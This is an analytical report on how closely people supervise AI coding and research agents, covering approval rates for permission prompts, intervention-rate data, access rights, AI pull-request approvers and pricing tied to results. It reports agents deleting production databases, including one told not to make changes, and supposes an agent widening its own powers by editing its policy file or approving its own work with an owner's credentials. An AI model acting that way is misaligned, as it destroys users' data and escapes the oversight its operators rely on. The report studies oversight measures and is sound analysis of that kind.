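Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The approval rate alone can't establish that many people click without reading, as Anthropic infers, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment is better evidence because Anthropic knew which answer was right.

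Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of single approval prompts. Many of these rejections were probably ordinary revisions rather than responses to danger, because a Claude Code user who wants a plan changed rejects it and explains what to change. The rejections still suggest that many users read the plans, since it's hard to ask for changes to something one hasn't read.

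The difference makes sense because users see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns what they want done, which they know better than anyone. In the middle of a task, they may see dozens of permission prompts, each with a technical question to which the answer is almost always yes.

If people pay more attention to plans than to single commands, a product that asks them to approve plans and leaves single commands to an automated check may get more useful judgement from them than one that asks about everything. Claude Code now works roughly like this in plan mode, where users who approve a plan can choose to continue in auto mode. But a person who approves a plan hasn't approved each action, so if the agent departs from the plan, only the check can stop it before the action takes effect.

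### People who check an AI's answers

Approval fatigue resembles an older problem called automation bias, in which people miss faults or follow a machine's recommendation despite other evidence. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia applies research on earlier automation to AI. A system may work reliably for months, so an employee learns that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, the company still expects that employee to step in and take responsibility.

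Five experiments independent of the companies that sell agents found a related effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released them in July 2026, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes them. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI, they became much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

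The participants faced hard questions and suggestions that were always wrong, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to an employee reviewing an agent that is usually right. The result is still evidence against the idea that people would catch an AI's errors if they had a reason to care.

Experts also follow an agent's advice, although Anthropic's own study of this is harder to interpret. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farmers worked. Each analyst made four choices of method, and for each one the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed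 their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed.

The agent had less influence on the analysts' final recommendations. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of them recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid notes that this effect wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold in the study's main analysis. Following a good argument for a reasonable option also isn't a failure of supervision. It is more troubling that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments to explain their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. A manager reading those explanations could easily have mistaken them for an independent check.

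Neither study tested permission prompts. Their findings are more relevant to companies that drop the prompts and rely on people to review the finished work, because a reviewer may adopt the agent's reasoning along with its results.

### When the supervision was already nominal

The new default removed much more supervision for some users than for others. Users who had been clicking yes without reading mainly gained a check that would probably stop more dangerous commands. Those who had already turned all the prompts off, as users had in a quarter of interactive sessions, kept that setting unless they agreed to switch. But users who had read every command carefully lost supervision unless they went back to Manual. Anthropic wrote in March that for such people auto mode was "arguably a regression".

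If working developers were as inattentive as the testers, they had been approving 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. The date of the new default is therefore good evidence of when Anthropic stopped requiring approval, but people may have stopped supervising long before that.

Companies also have a practical reason to stop asking for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that agents in its staff's sessions spent 80% of the time waiting for a person, though they may often have been waiting for new instructions rather than approval. Anthropic also estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

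Many developers still review what an agent produces. Anthropic says that Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run Claude Code in auto mode and have engineers review the finished pull requests. But reviewing a pull request doesn't help if the agent has already deleted somebody else's files or sent data to a website.

A company could repeat Anthropic's experiment to test whether its own staff reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. It would occasionally show them a fake dangerous command and count how many people refused it.

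## Usage data: how often people step in

Usage logs show how people use an agent, whereas a new default setting shows only what the company lets it do. The logs can be used to calculate an intervention rate, which is how often people stop, correct or take over from an agent per session, task or action. Outsiders rarely see these logs. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of AI agents, found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Many of the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it is measuring.

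### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two samples. In Claude Code, the company could follow interactive sessions from start to finish. In its API, which customers use to build their own agents, it could see only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude made the interpretive judgements, such as how complex a task was, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data.

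People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts it.)

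Part of this difference may be because people who use an agent heavily were more willing to trust it from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, though it acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to continue alone.

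Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were broad, with 5% of users allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had more or less switched off the prompts for shell commands if the figures cover all active users, but only about half of them had, or a quarter of all active users, if the figures cover only those with rules.

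Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure counts people who did so even once, so it is weak evidence of habit. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, which is a better measure, although someone could still have been watching the screen.

Now that most new users start in auto mode, the share of sessions without prompts will rise even if nobody trusts the agent more than before.

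### Fewer interventions, or easier sessions

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may well have improved, but the average number of interventions also depends on which tasks the staff gave it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an easy session needs 2 interventions and a hard one needs 8. If a share $h$ of sessions is hard, the average is

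$$2(1-h) + 8h = 2 + 6h.$$

If 57% of sessions are hard, people step in an average of 5.4 times per session, and if 22% are hard, the average is 3.3. The staff could therefore have caused the whole fall by giving the agent more small jobs, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

A change in the mix of sessions can also hide progress. If the share of hard sessions had risen from 22% to 57%, and interventions per hard session had fallen from 8 to about 4.3, the overall average would have stayed at 3.3 interventions per session.

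The mix of work in Claude Code did change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. It isn't clear whether this shift would raise or lower the number of interventions. Anthropic estimates from freelance marketplace prices for similar jobs that the work in an average session became 27% more valuable, which is some evidence that tasks weren't getting easier. But the study covered a much wider group of users than the staff figures, and the two periods only partly overlap.

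Anthropic has the data to show whether the agent needed less help with the same kind of work. It sorted its staff's sessions into four levels of complexity to calculate the success rate, so it could also count the interventions at each level.

Even then, the amount of work in a session varies. An engineer who used to spend the day in one session and step in six times might now run three sessions and step in twice in each. The engineer would still step in six times a day, but the rate per session would have fallen by two thirds.

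### Logs from open-source developers

For *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish them, so the data doesn't depend on the companies that sell the agents. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the researchers used only those sessions to measure how often people stepped in.

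Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. But they also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting this pushback along with interruptions raises the intervention rate for the same sessions from 4.5% to about 50%.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Stanford logs, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Those logs come from developers who publish their sessions, who are early adopters and may work differently from other users. Both teams also used models for much of the labelling, so it's hard to know which result is more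 accurate.

The quality of an agent's work can change even if people step in at the same rate. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security faults per thousand lines of the resulting code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed, and scanners make mistakes, but users' objections apparently didn't make the agent's code as secure as code people wrote themselves.

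Users also kept 65% of what the agent produced in these sessions, compared with 56% when person and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's output may have been better, or users may have examined it less.

### Agents in other kinds of work

Anthropic's API sample covers more kinds of agent, though software engineering still accounts for nearly half of the calls. Claude judged that 73% of calls had a person in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. The overall figure would therefore fall if customers moved to more complex tasks, even if they supervised each kind of task as closely as before.

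The 73% is a share of calls, not of agents. Suppose one coding agent makes 730 calls while an engineer supervises it, and nine other agents make 30 calls each unsupervised. A person is then involved in 73% of the calls but with only one of the ten agents.

Anthropic calls its estimate of human involvement an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For example, a log may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating that person's message. But the true figure could also be higher, because customers' staff may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

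In a sample of nearly a million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Human involvement matters far more in these than in the many calls that only read a file, but the two percentages don't show how many of them involved a person. Some of the 8,000 may also have been tests, which Anthropic couldn't separate from real work.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 86 practitioners with a system in use or in a pilot, 60 reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes. Among these agents, 68% run for at most 10 steps and 47% for fewer than five. The interviews suggest that teams often set these limits deliberately to make their agents more reliable.

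With 60 answers, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere between about 56% and 80%. The sample also wasn't random, since many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The survey is about a year old. It is still a useful check on Anthropic's figures because it covers agents built on several companies' models and used in finance, health care and other fields.

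In Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, Claude Code took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100, so ten steps may not mean close supervision. The comparison is rough because a step and an action may not be the same size. The number of steps also doesn't show whether the person reads anything when the agent stops.

### Research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, the company's researchers stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but the company says its agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

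OpenAI reports on tasks of similar length, so its researchers couldn't lower this figure just by giving agents shorter tasks, which could lower Anthropic's average. But the figure counts tasks with "one or more" interventions, so a task where a researcher stepped in once counts the same as one where they stepped in ten times. It also leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody stepped in. A classifier judged the outcomes, much as Claude did for Anthropic.

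People probably don't watch most of this work as it happens. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent all day watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of what the agents did. Researchers can glance at several agents at once or read the results afterwards, but they also have their own work to do.

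Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026 it reported a share of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude leads under human supervision, so the share could reach 100% while a person still reviewed every result. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index measures who directs the work more than who checks it. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions measured something similar and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who lets the agent decide nearly everything about how to do the work may still review the finished code line by line.

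Outsiders can't easily verify either company's figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### The case for a "deployment overhang"

Anthropic's data on the longest turns in Claude Code supports the claim that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is better evidence than Anthropic's comparison with METR's estimates. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

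That rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if the models' ability had been the only limit, the longest turns should have jumped with each release. A steady rise fits better with users gradually coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. But users may also need weeks to learn what a new model can do, which would smooth out the effect of better models.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. The agents presumably hadn't become less capable, so a measure based on one turn in a thousand seems to depend heavily on who uses the product and for what. In the Stanford logs the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes, so long turns also occur outside Anthropic's data.

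OpenAI's result is some evidence against a large overhang on long tasks. If researchers intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, at least some of those tasks would probably have failed without help. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people also interrupt agents that would have recovered on their own.

A company could test the claim directly by randomly assigning similar tasks to either agents that people supervise as usual or agents that nobody may interrupt. Experts would then grade the results without knowing which agents produced them. If there is an overhang, the unsupervised agents' work should be about as good as the supervised agents' work.

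### Why an intervention rate might fall

A falling intervention rate may mean that the agent has improved, that its tasks have become easier, or that people have stopped paying attention. The agent may also have begun to ask questions before anyone needs to interrupt, in which case people are still involved. Or an automated check may now stop the agent in a person's place, which a count of human interventions would miss. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, auto mode's check blocked the agent at least once in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

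More data could separate these explanations. The table shows what an observer would expect to find if only one of them were true.

| Explanation | Interventions on tasks of equal difficulty | Errors left in work nobody touched | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | Fall | Fall | Fewer repairs later |
| Easier tasks | No change | No change at equal difficulty | Smaller share of hard tasks |
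| Less attentive people | Fall | Rise | More repairs later |
| Agent asks first | Fall | Little change | More questions per task |
| Automated check steps in | Fall | Depends on the check | More blocked actions |

A low intervention rate could well reflect inattention. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, for example, would have had a very low rate. An auditor can look for inattention by checking a random sample of the work that nobody corrected.

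Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong. People catch 80 of the errors, so they intervene in 8% of tasks. A year later, they intervene in 4% of another 1,000 tasks. If the agent now makes 50 errors and people still catch 80% of them, 10 errors remain among the 960 tasks where no one intervened, or about 1%. If it still makes 100 errors but people catch only 40, 60 remain, or about 6%. An auditor who checked 300 of those 960 tasks would expect to find about 3 errors in the first case and 19 in the second.

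Some companies already do part of this. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that use a second model to score how reliable each output is. Experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One of these teams runs an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers.

Records of how people spend their time would also help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking this for AI researchers. If people had merely stopped checking, they should eventually spend more time on repairs as the missed errors surface. How soon depends on the work. A failed test can expose a bad code change within minutes, but a mistake in an insurance request may surface only when the insurer delays the patient's treatment or refuses to pay.

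## Write access to production systems, and its withdrawal after failures

How much damage an agent could do while nobody is stepping in depends on its access rights, which an intervention rate doesn't measure. A code agent with write access might break a shop's checkout page in seconds, while one that can only suggest edits can't break the page even if people barely watch the agent. Access rights are also easier to establish than how closely people are watching, because a system either accepts a command from the agent or refuses it.

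### The ladder of rights

An online shop could give its agents these rights, listed roughly from least to most dangerous:

1. Read: the agent can look at code, logs or orders.
2. Propose a change: it suggests an edit, which an engineer has to copy into the code.
3. Open a pull request: it submits the edit to the repository, the shared store of the shop's code, where others can test and review it.
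4. Approve: its approval counts towards the number a change needs.
5. Merge: it can make an approved change part of the shop's code.
6. Deploy: it can put the new version on the production system, where customers use it.
7. Alter live data: it can edit or delete customers' records directly.
8. Hold credentials: it has its own passwords or access keys and can use them without asking.
9. Spend money: it can pay refunds, rent servers or place orders.

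An agent can skip steps on the ladder. The shop's refund agent, for example, spends money but has no access to code. Rights can also combine. If the shop automatically deploys merged code, an agent that can merge code can in effect deploy it. Credentials carry a similar risk, because a key created for one small job may also let the agent delete a database.

An agent that can only open pull requests has to wait for someone else to approve its changes before they take effect, but it may not have to wait once its own approval counts.

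### Branch protection, staged release and rollback

Branch protection is a set of rules that a change must satisfy before anyone can merge it into the main version of the code. A team might require passing tests and two approvals. Many teams also use auto-merge, which Harness' *Auto-merge pull requests* describes as queuing a pull request to merge as soon as it meets every requirement. Charlie Labs, a software vendor, points out in its documentation that auto-merge doesn't bypass the rules. But if machines can satisfy all the rules, no person has to act after a pull request is opened for it to be merged.

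Companies can also limit the damage from a change after they merge it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for its coding agent. The tests run again on the latest code with the change included. New features usually start behind a flag, a switch that controls who gets them, and Anthropic's employees use them first. The company then releases the new version to users on its "latest" channel, and later to users on its "stable" channel. If something goes wrong, engineers can switch off the flag or restore the earlier code.

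With staged release, merged code may not take effect immediately. Customers see no difference while its feature flag is off, and if a person decides when to switch the flag on, that person still controls the release, even without having read the code. An unreviewed merge is therefore weaker evidence of unsupervised operation than an unreviewed deployment. Easy rollback also gives a company reason to require fewer reviewers for changes it can fully undo.

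### When the author's system is also the reviewer

Separation of duties is the principle that whoever makes a change or a payment shouldn't also approve it. It protects a company against dishonest employees and honest ones who can't see their own mistakes. If the same AI model writes and approves the code, the company may lose much of this protection, even if two separate agents do the work.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the agent's catches 80% of the faults. Ten get through. If the reviewer instead runs on the same model and shares the misunderstanding behind half of the faults, it misses those 25 and catches 80% of the rest, so 30 get through, three times as many. A hurried human reviewer who caught only 30% of the faults would let 35 through.

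Anthropic tries to reduce shared errors by giving the reviewing agent a fresh context, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning behind the author's mistakes. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. This should help with mistakes specific to one session, but probably less with mistakes the model makes every time.

The change in who may approve pull requests is recent. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced an AI reviewer in March because each engineer's code output had grown 200% in a year and many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". The Reddit account ClaudeOfficial told users at the time that the product "won't approve PRs. That's still a human call", but eight months later Anthropic launched a product that can approve them.

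In a course for customers, Anthropic warns that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough to keep duties separate, because GitHub, where many companies keep their code, can count a bot's approval. The course recommends assigning every part of the code to human owners and requiring their approval. A company should also cancel approvals when someone adds new code, let nobody bypass the rules, and keep the owners' passwords away from agents. An agent with an owner's password could approve its own work in that person's name.

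### Claude Ship

Anthropic launched Claude Ship in November 2026 for customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts:

- Code Review looks for faults in a pull request and posts what it finds. It is generally available, while the other two parts are in beta.
- PR Steward fixes failed tests, conflicts with other people's changes and problems that reviewers have raised. It explains each fix and how to undo it, but can't approve or merge anything.
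- Claude Approvals reads a policy that the team has written and stored with its code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and send others to a person.

A team's policy might let Claude approve corrections to help pages if Code Review finds no serious fault, but require a person to approve anything involving payments. An agent could then open a pull request to fix a help page, PR Steward could repair a failed test, and Claude Approvals could approve the result. If auto-merge is on and the team's other rules allow it, the change merges. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's documentation confirms that a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it.

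Nobody reviews the individual change before it merges, so if the organization also deploys it automatically, the agent is unsupervised for that kind of work, even though people wrote the policy. The policy file then needs protection, because an agent that could edit it could widen its own powers. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a safeguard of this type in Claude Code's "/ship" command, which lets a developer hand over a single pull request. The command won't automatically commit changes to certain files that set rules for agents.

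The number of companies that adopt Claude Approvals won't measure how many have removed their reviewers, because a team can require Claude's approval in addition to a person's or accept it in place of a person's. Anthropic is also offering eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits if they claim by 15 January 2027, so some early use may be from teams trying it for free. Some companies can't adopt it, including those with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration.

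ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The company recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode to build confidence in its decisions before making its approval part of their branch protection.

An observe-only trial has to be long to be informative. If Claude would have approved 300 changes and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them, the true rate of bad approvals could still be about 1%. For a team that merges 2,000 routine changes a month, that would be 20 bad merges. The reviewers must also check carefully, or they will miss the same faults Claude missed and conclude that it was right.

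In Anthropic's own example of Claude Ship at work, a product manager asked about a confusing page of documentation, and an agent opened a pull request to correct it. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, and Claude Approvals passed it. A documentation reviewer, apparently a person, had also signed off, so this isn't quite an example of a change merging without human review.

### Anthropic's figures on merges and reverts

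Anthropic says its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that no independent party has checked these figures. Anthropic also describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the results can't be attributed to the product alone.

The number of reverts may still have risen. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5%, it reverts 50. If it later merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, it reverts 60, although the rate has fallen by 40%. Agents may also split work into smaller changes, each less likely to break something. Engineers who deal with a fault by switching off a flag or adding a fix may not need to revert anything, so investing in flags could lower the revert rate without improving the code.

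The team's aim is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. An automated classifier reads each change and sets its level of risk. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's report, lists the levels:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
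| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the first has put it in the lowest level. These rules are better evidence than a product launch because Anthropic is applying them to software it sells and would suffer if they failed. But the levels don't show what share of changes merge without human approval, which is what an observer would most want to know. The team tracks the median and 95th percentile of human approvals per pull request, so it could publish a good measure.

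Other figures suggest that agents do most of the work, but they don't show that it goes unreviewed. Willison (2026), a software developer who interviewed two members of the team, reports that an agent working through the chat program Slack landed 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests by July. People still reviewed critical changes.

The volume of changes is stronger evidence. The number merged each day into Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Even at five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working full-time. People probably don't read most of them closely.

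### Other companies' AI reviewers

GitHub began letting its own AI reviewer approve pull requests almost three months before Anthropic launched Claude Ship. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) says that the feature is off by default, but if an administrator enables it, Copilot's approval counts towards the number a repository requires. Administrators can limit it to certain files, so a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to payments. A smaller competitor, cubic, also offers automatic approval of low-risk changes, which is off by default and has a trial mode.

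At least three vendors now sell tools that let AI agents approve changes, but customers have to turn this on in GitHub and cubic, and Claude Approvals does nothing until a team adds a policy file. Because these features are optional, they are weaker evidence of a move to unsupervised operation than a new default would be.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system the network company built itself, in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers look for problems such as security faults and slow code. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single review. The system approves clean code and can block a merge if it finds a serious fault. By April it had handled tens of thousands of merge requests.

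Cloudflare calls this an "initial pass". A reviewer that can only block makes it harder for a change to get through, and people can still read whatever it passes. The ability to approve matters only if the company accepts that approval as sufficient. Cloudflare's system can also use models from different providers, so one provider's model could check code written by another's, which might reduce the number of errors that both miss.

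Developers can skip review without any of these products. ITPro reports that half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. They may later test that code in other ways, so the figure doesn't measure how much unread code reaches customers.

### A baseline from 2025

Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 pull requests by coding agents from May to July 2025, before these approval features existed. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that in 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it. The share was close to 90% when it included cases where one person reviewed the work and left it unchanged.

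Usually, therefore, only one person was involved. In many of these projects, that developer had probably also requested the code, so there was already little separation of duties. A tool that approves changes automatically would leave these projects with no human reviewer, while a company that normally requires two approvals might still have one.

Pull requests with one reviewer were merged about as often (81.2%) as those with several (80.3%). This doesn't show that one reviewer is as good as several, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes, and the study didn't count reverts or faults afterwards.

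The sample covers public repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to show interest, so it may not represent private company code. The median repository had only one or two agent pull requests in the three months, but a few heavy users raised the average to about 50 among repositories with one to five contributors. At two a quarter, a team would need more than 37 years to collect the 300 changes in the observe-only example, so most of these projects could not have tested an automatic approver on their own code.

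Researchers could repeat the study with pull requests from 2027 and count those merged without human approval. A rise from the 2025 level would be good evidence that human review was declining, provided they compared similar projects and kinds of change.

### What companies do after a failure

A company can easily give an agent more access while nothing is going wrong. After a failure, it knows more about the risk and can restore human supervision, narrow the agent's access, or carry on as before. Its choice at that point is better evidence of its commitment to unsupervised operation than the original launch.

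In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building software from written instructions, deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between the databases the agent uses for development and those that hold live data. The change removed a dangerous permission but left safer ones, such as writing code. It relied more on a technical barrier than on people watching the agent.

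Another agent deleted a database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, so one vendor's remedy evidently hadn't solved the problem elsewhere. After an incident like this, it is useful to know whether the agent gets its credentials back, whether the new ones still allow it to delete live data, and whether a person must now approve deletions. A company that gives the agent back only read access to the database hasn't restored unsupervised operation, even if it announces that the agent is back.

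OpenAI paused an internal deployment in July 2026, later restored it, and paused again in September. Pauses are disruptive for a company whose researchers rely on agents as heavily as OpenAI's did by August, so they are some evidence that it took the problems seriously, but poor evidence of how closely people had been supervising the agents before. The restoration would be better evidence about supervision if OpenAI had returned the same rights without adding reviewers, limits or automated checks.

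A company may fully restore an agent's write access after a failure because the access saves money, even if it doesn't think the agent is safe. Suppose automatic approval saves engineers ten minutes on each of 2,000 changes a month. At $100 an hour, that is worth about $400,000 a year. If the company expects one $200,000 failure a year, it would still save money by restoring access. Its decision would show that it expected the savings to exceed its own losses, and it might have ignored customers' losses.

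A company may also restore access because it can no longer manage without the agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of its code in mind. Code review used to help engineers build that picture. If they stop reading each other's changes for a year, they may review slowly and badly when the company needs them to start again. That loss of ability would be worrying, and it would make the withdrawal of supervision harder to reverse and therefore a more reliable sign of the move to unsupervised operation.

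California's regulator publicly announced that it had withdrawn Cruise's permission to run robotaxis without drivers. But a software company can remove an agent's write access and restore it the same day without telling anyone, so public reports of failures probably miss many withdrawals, especially brief ones.

### Which rights outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check the lower rungs of the ladder more easily than the upper ones:

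| Right | Best evidence | Who can usually see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, approve or merge a change | Repository history | Anyone, if the repository is public | An agent may use a person's account |
| Deploy or alter live data | Audit log, a record of who did what and when | The company and its auditors | The company may share only part of it |
| Hold credentials | List of access keys and what each allows | The company and its auditors | Someone may have left a key off the list |
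| Spend money | Payment records | The company, its bank and its auditors | They don't show who was watching |

Public repositories are the best place to start. An observer could count merged pull requests approved only by bots and read any approval policy stored with the code. But most of Claude Ship's customers are companies, which tend to keep their code private, so much of the change may not be visible in public repositories.

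Another problem is that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person, as Charlie Labs notes. Claude Code's "/ship" command opens pull requests in the developer's name, so even ordinary use can make an agent's work look like a person's. Timing can sometimes expose the difference. For example, if one account approves 200 long pull requests in an hour, nobody is reading them.

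For private systems, outsiders need an attestation, a signed statement that something was true at a particular time. An auditor might attest that a bank's branch protection settings required a person's approval for every change in October, or that its agents held no key that could delete customer data. The statement's reliability depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who sees the settings on only one day needs the log of changes to them to rule out that the bank changed them the next day.

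## Prices and guarantees tied to results

Outsiders rarely see a company's audit logs, but they can often read a vendor's prices, which determine who pays when an agent fails. Software companies traditionally charged per seat, a fee for each employee who used the product. Many AI companies instead charge by use, for example per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor charges only when the agent achieves a defined result, such as resolving a customer enquiry, but pays for the computing either way.

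### Why vendors stopped charging by the seat

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched an agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved enquiry. (The company also renamed itself Fin in May 2026, but "Fin" here means the agent.) Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains the choice in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Under per-seat pricing, Intercom would have lost revenue as Fin improved, because a customer with 1,000 service employees might eventually need only 200 seats. Intercom also considered charging per conversation, but buyers in early 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. A vendor may therefore charge per result because buyers distrust its agent, rather than because the vendor is confident in it.

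Other vendors followed. Sierra, a start-up, published *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* in December 2024, which describes charging for resolved conversations and for other results, such as a saved subscription. Salesforce's Help Agent, available since July 2026, costs $2 per resolution, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* notes that Salesforce also still sells agents per conversation, per action and per user.

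OpenAI has reportedly begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support enquiries. The evidence is weak, because PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) attributes the claim to a report in The Information that cited one unnamed source. An offer also doesn't show how many customers accepted it.

### The break-even success rate

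Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the customer pays a price $P$ for each success, each attempt costs the vendor $c$, and the vendor pays a penalty $L$ for each failure. The vendor's average profit per attempt is

$$pP - (1-p)L - c.$$

The vendor breaks even when this is zero, which happens at a success rate of

$$p^* = \frac{c + L}{P + L}.$$

If the price is $1 and an attempt costs 30 cents, a vendor that pays no penalty breaks even at a success rate of 30%. A $2 penalty raises the break-even rate to about 77%.

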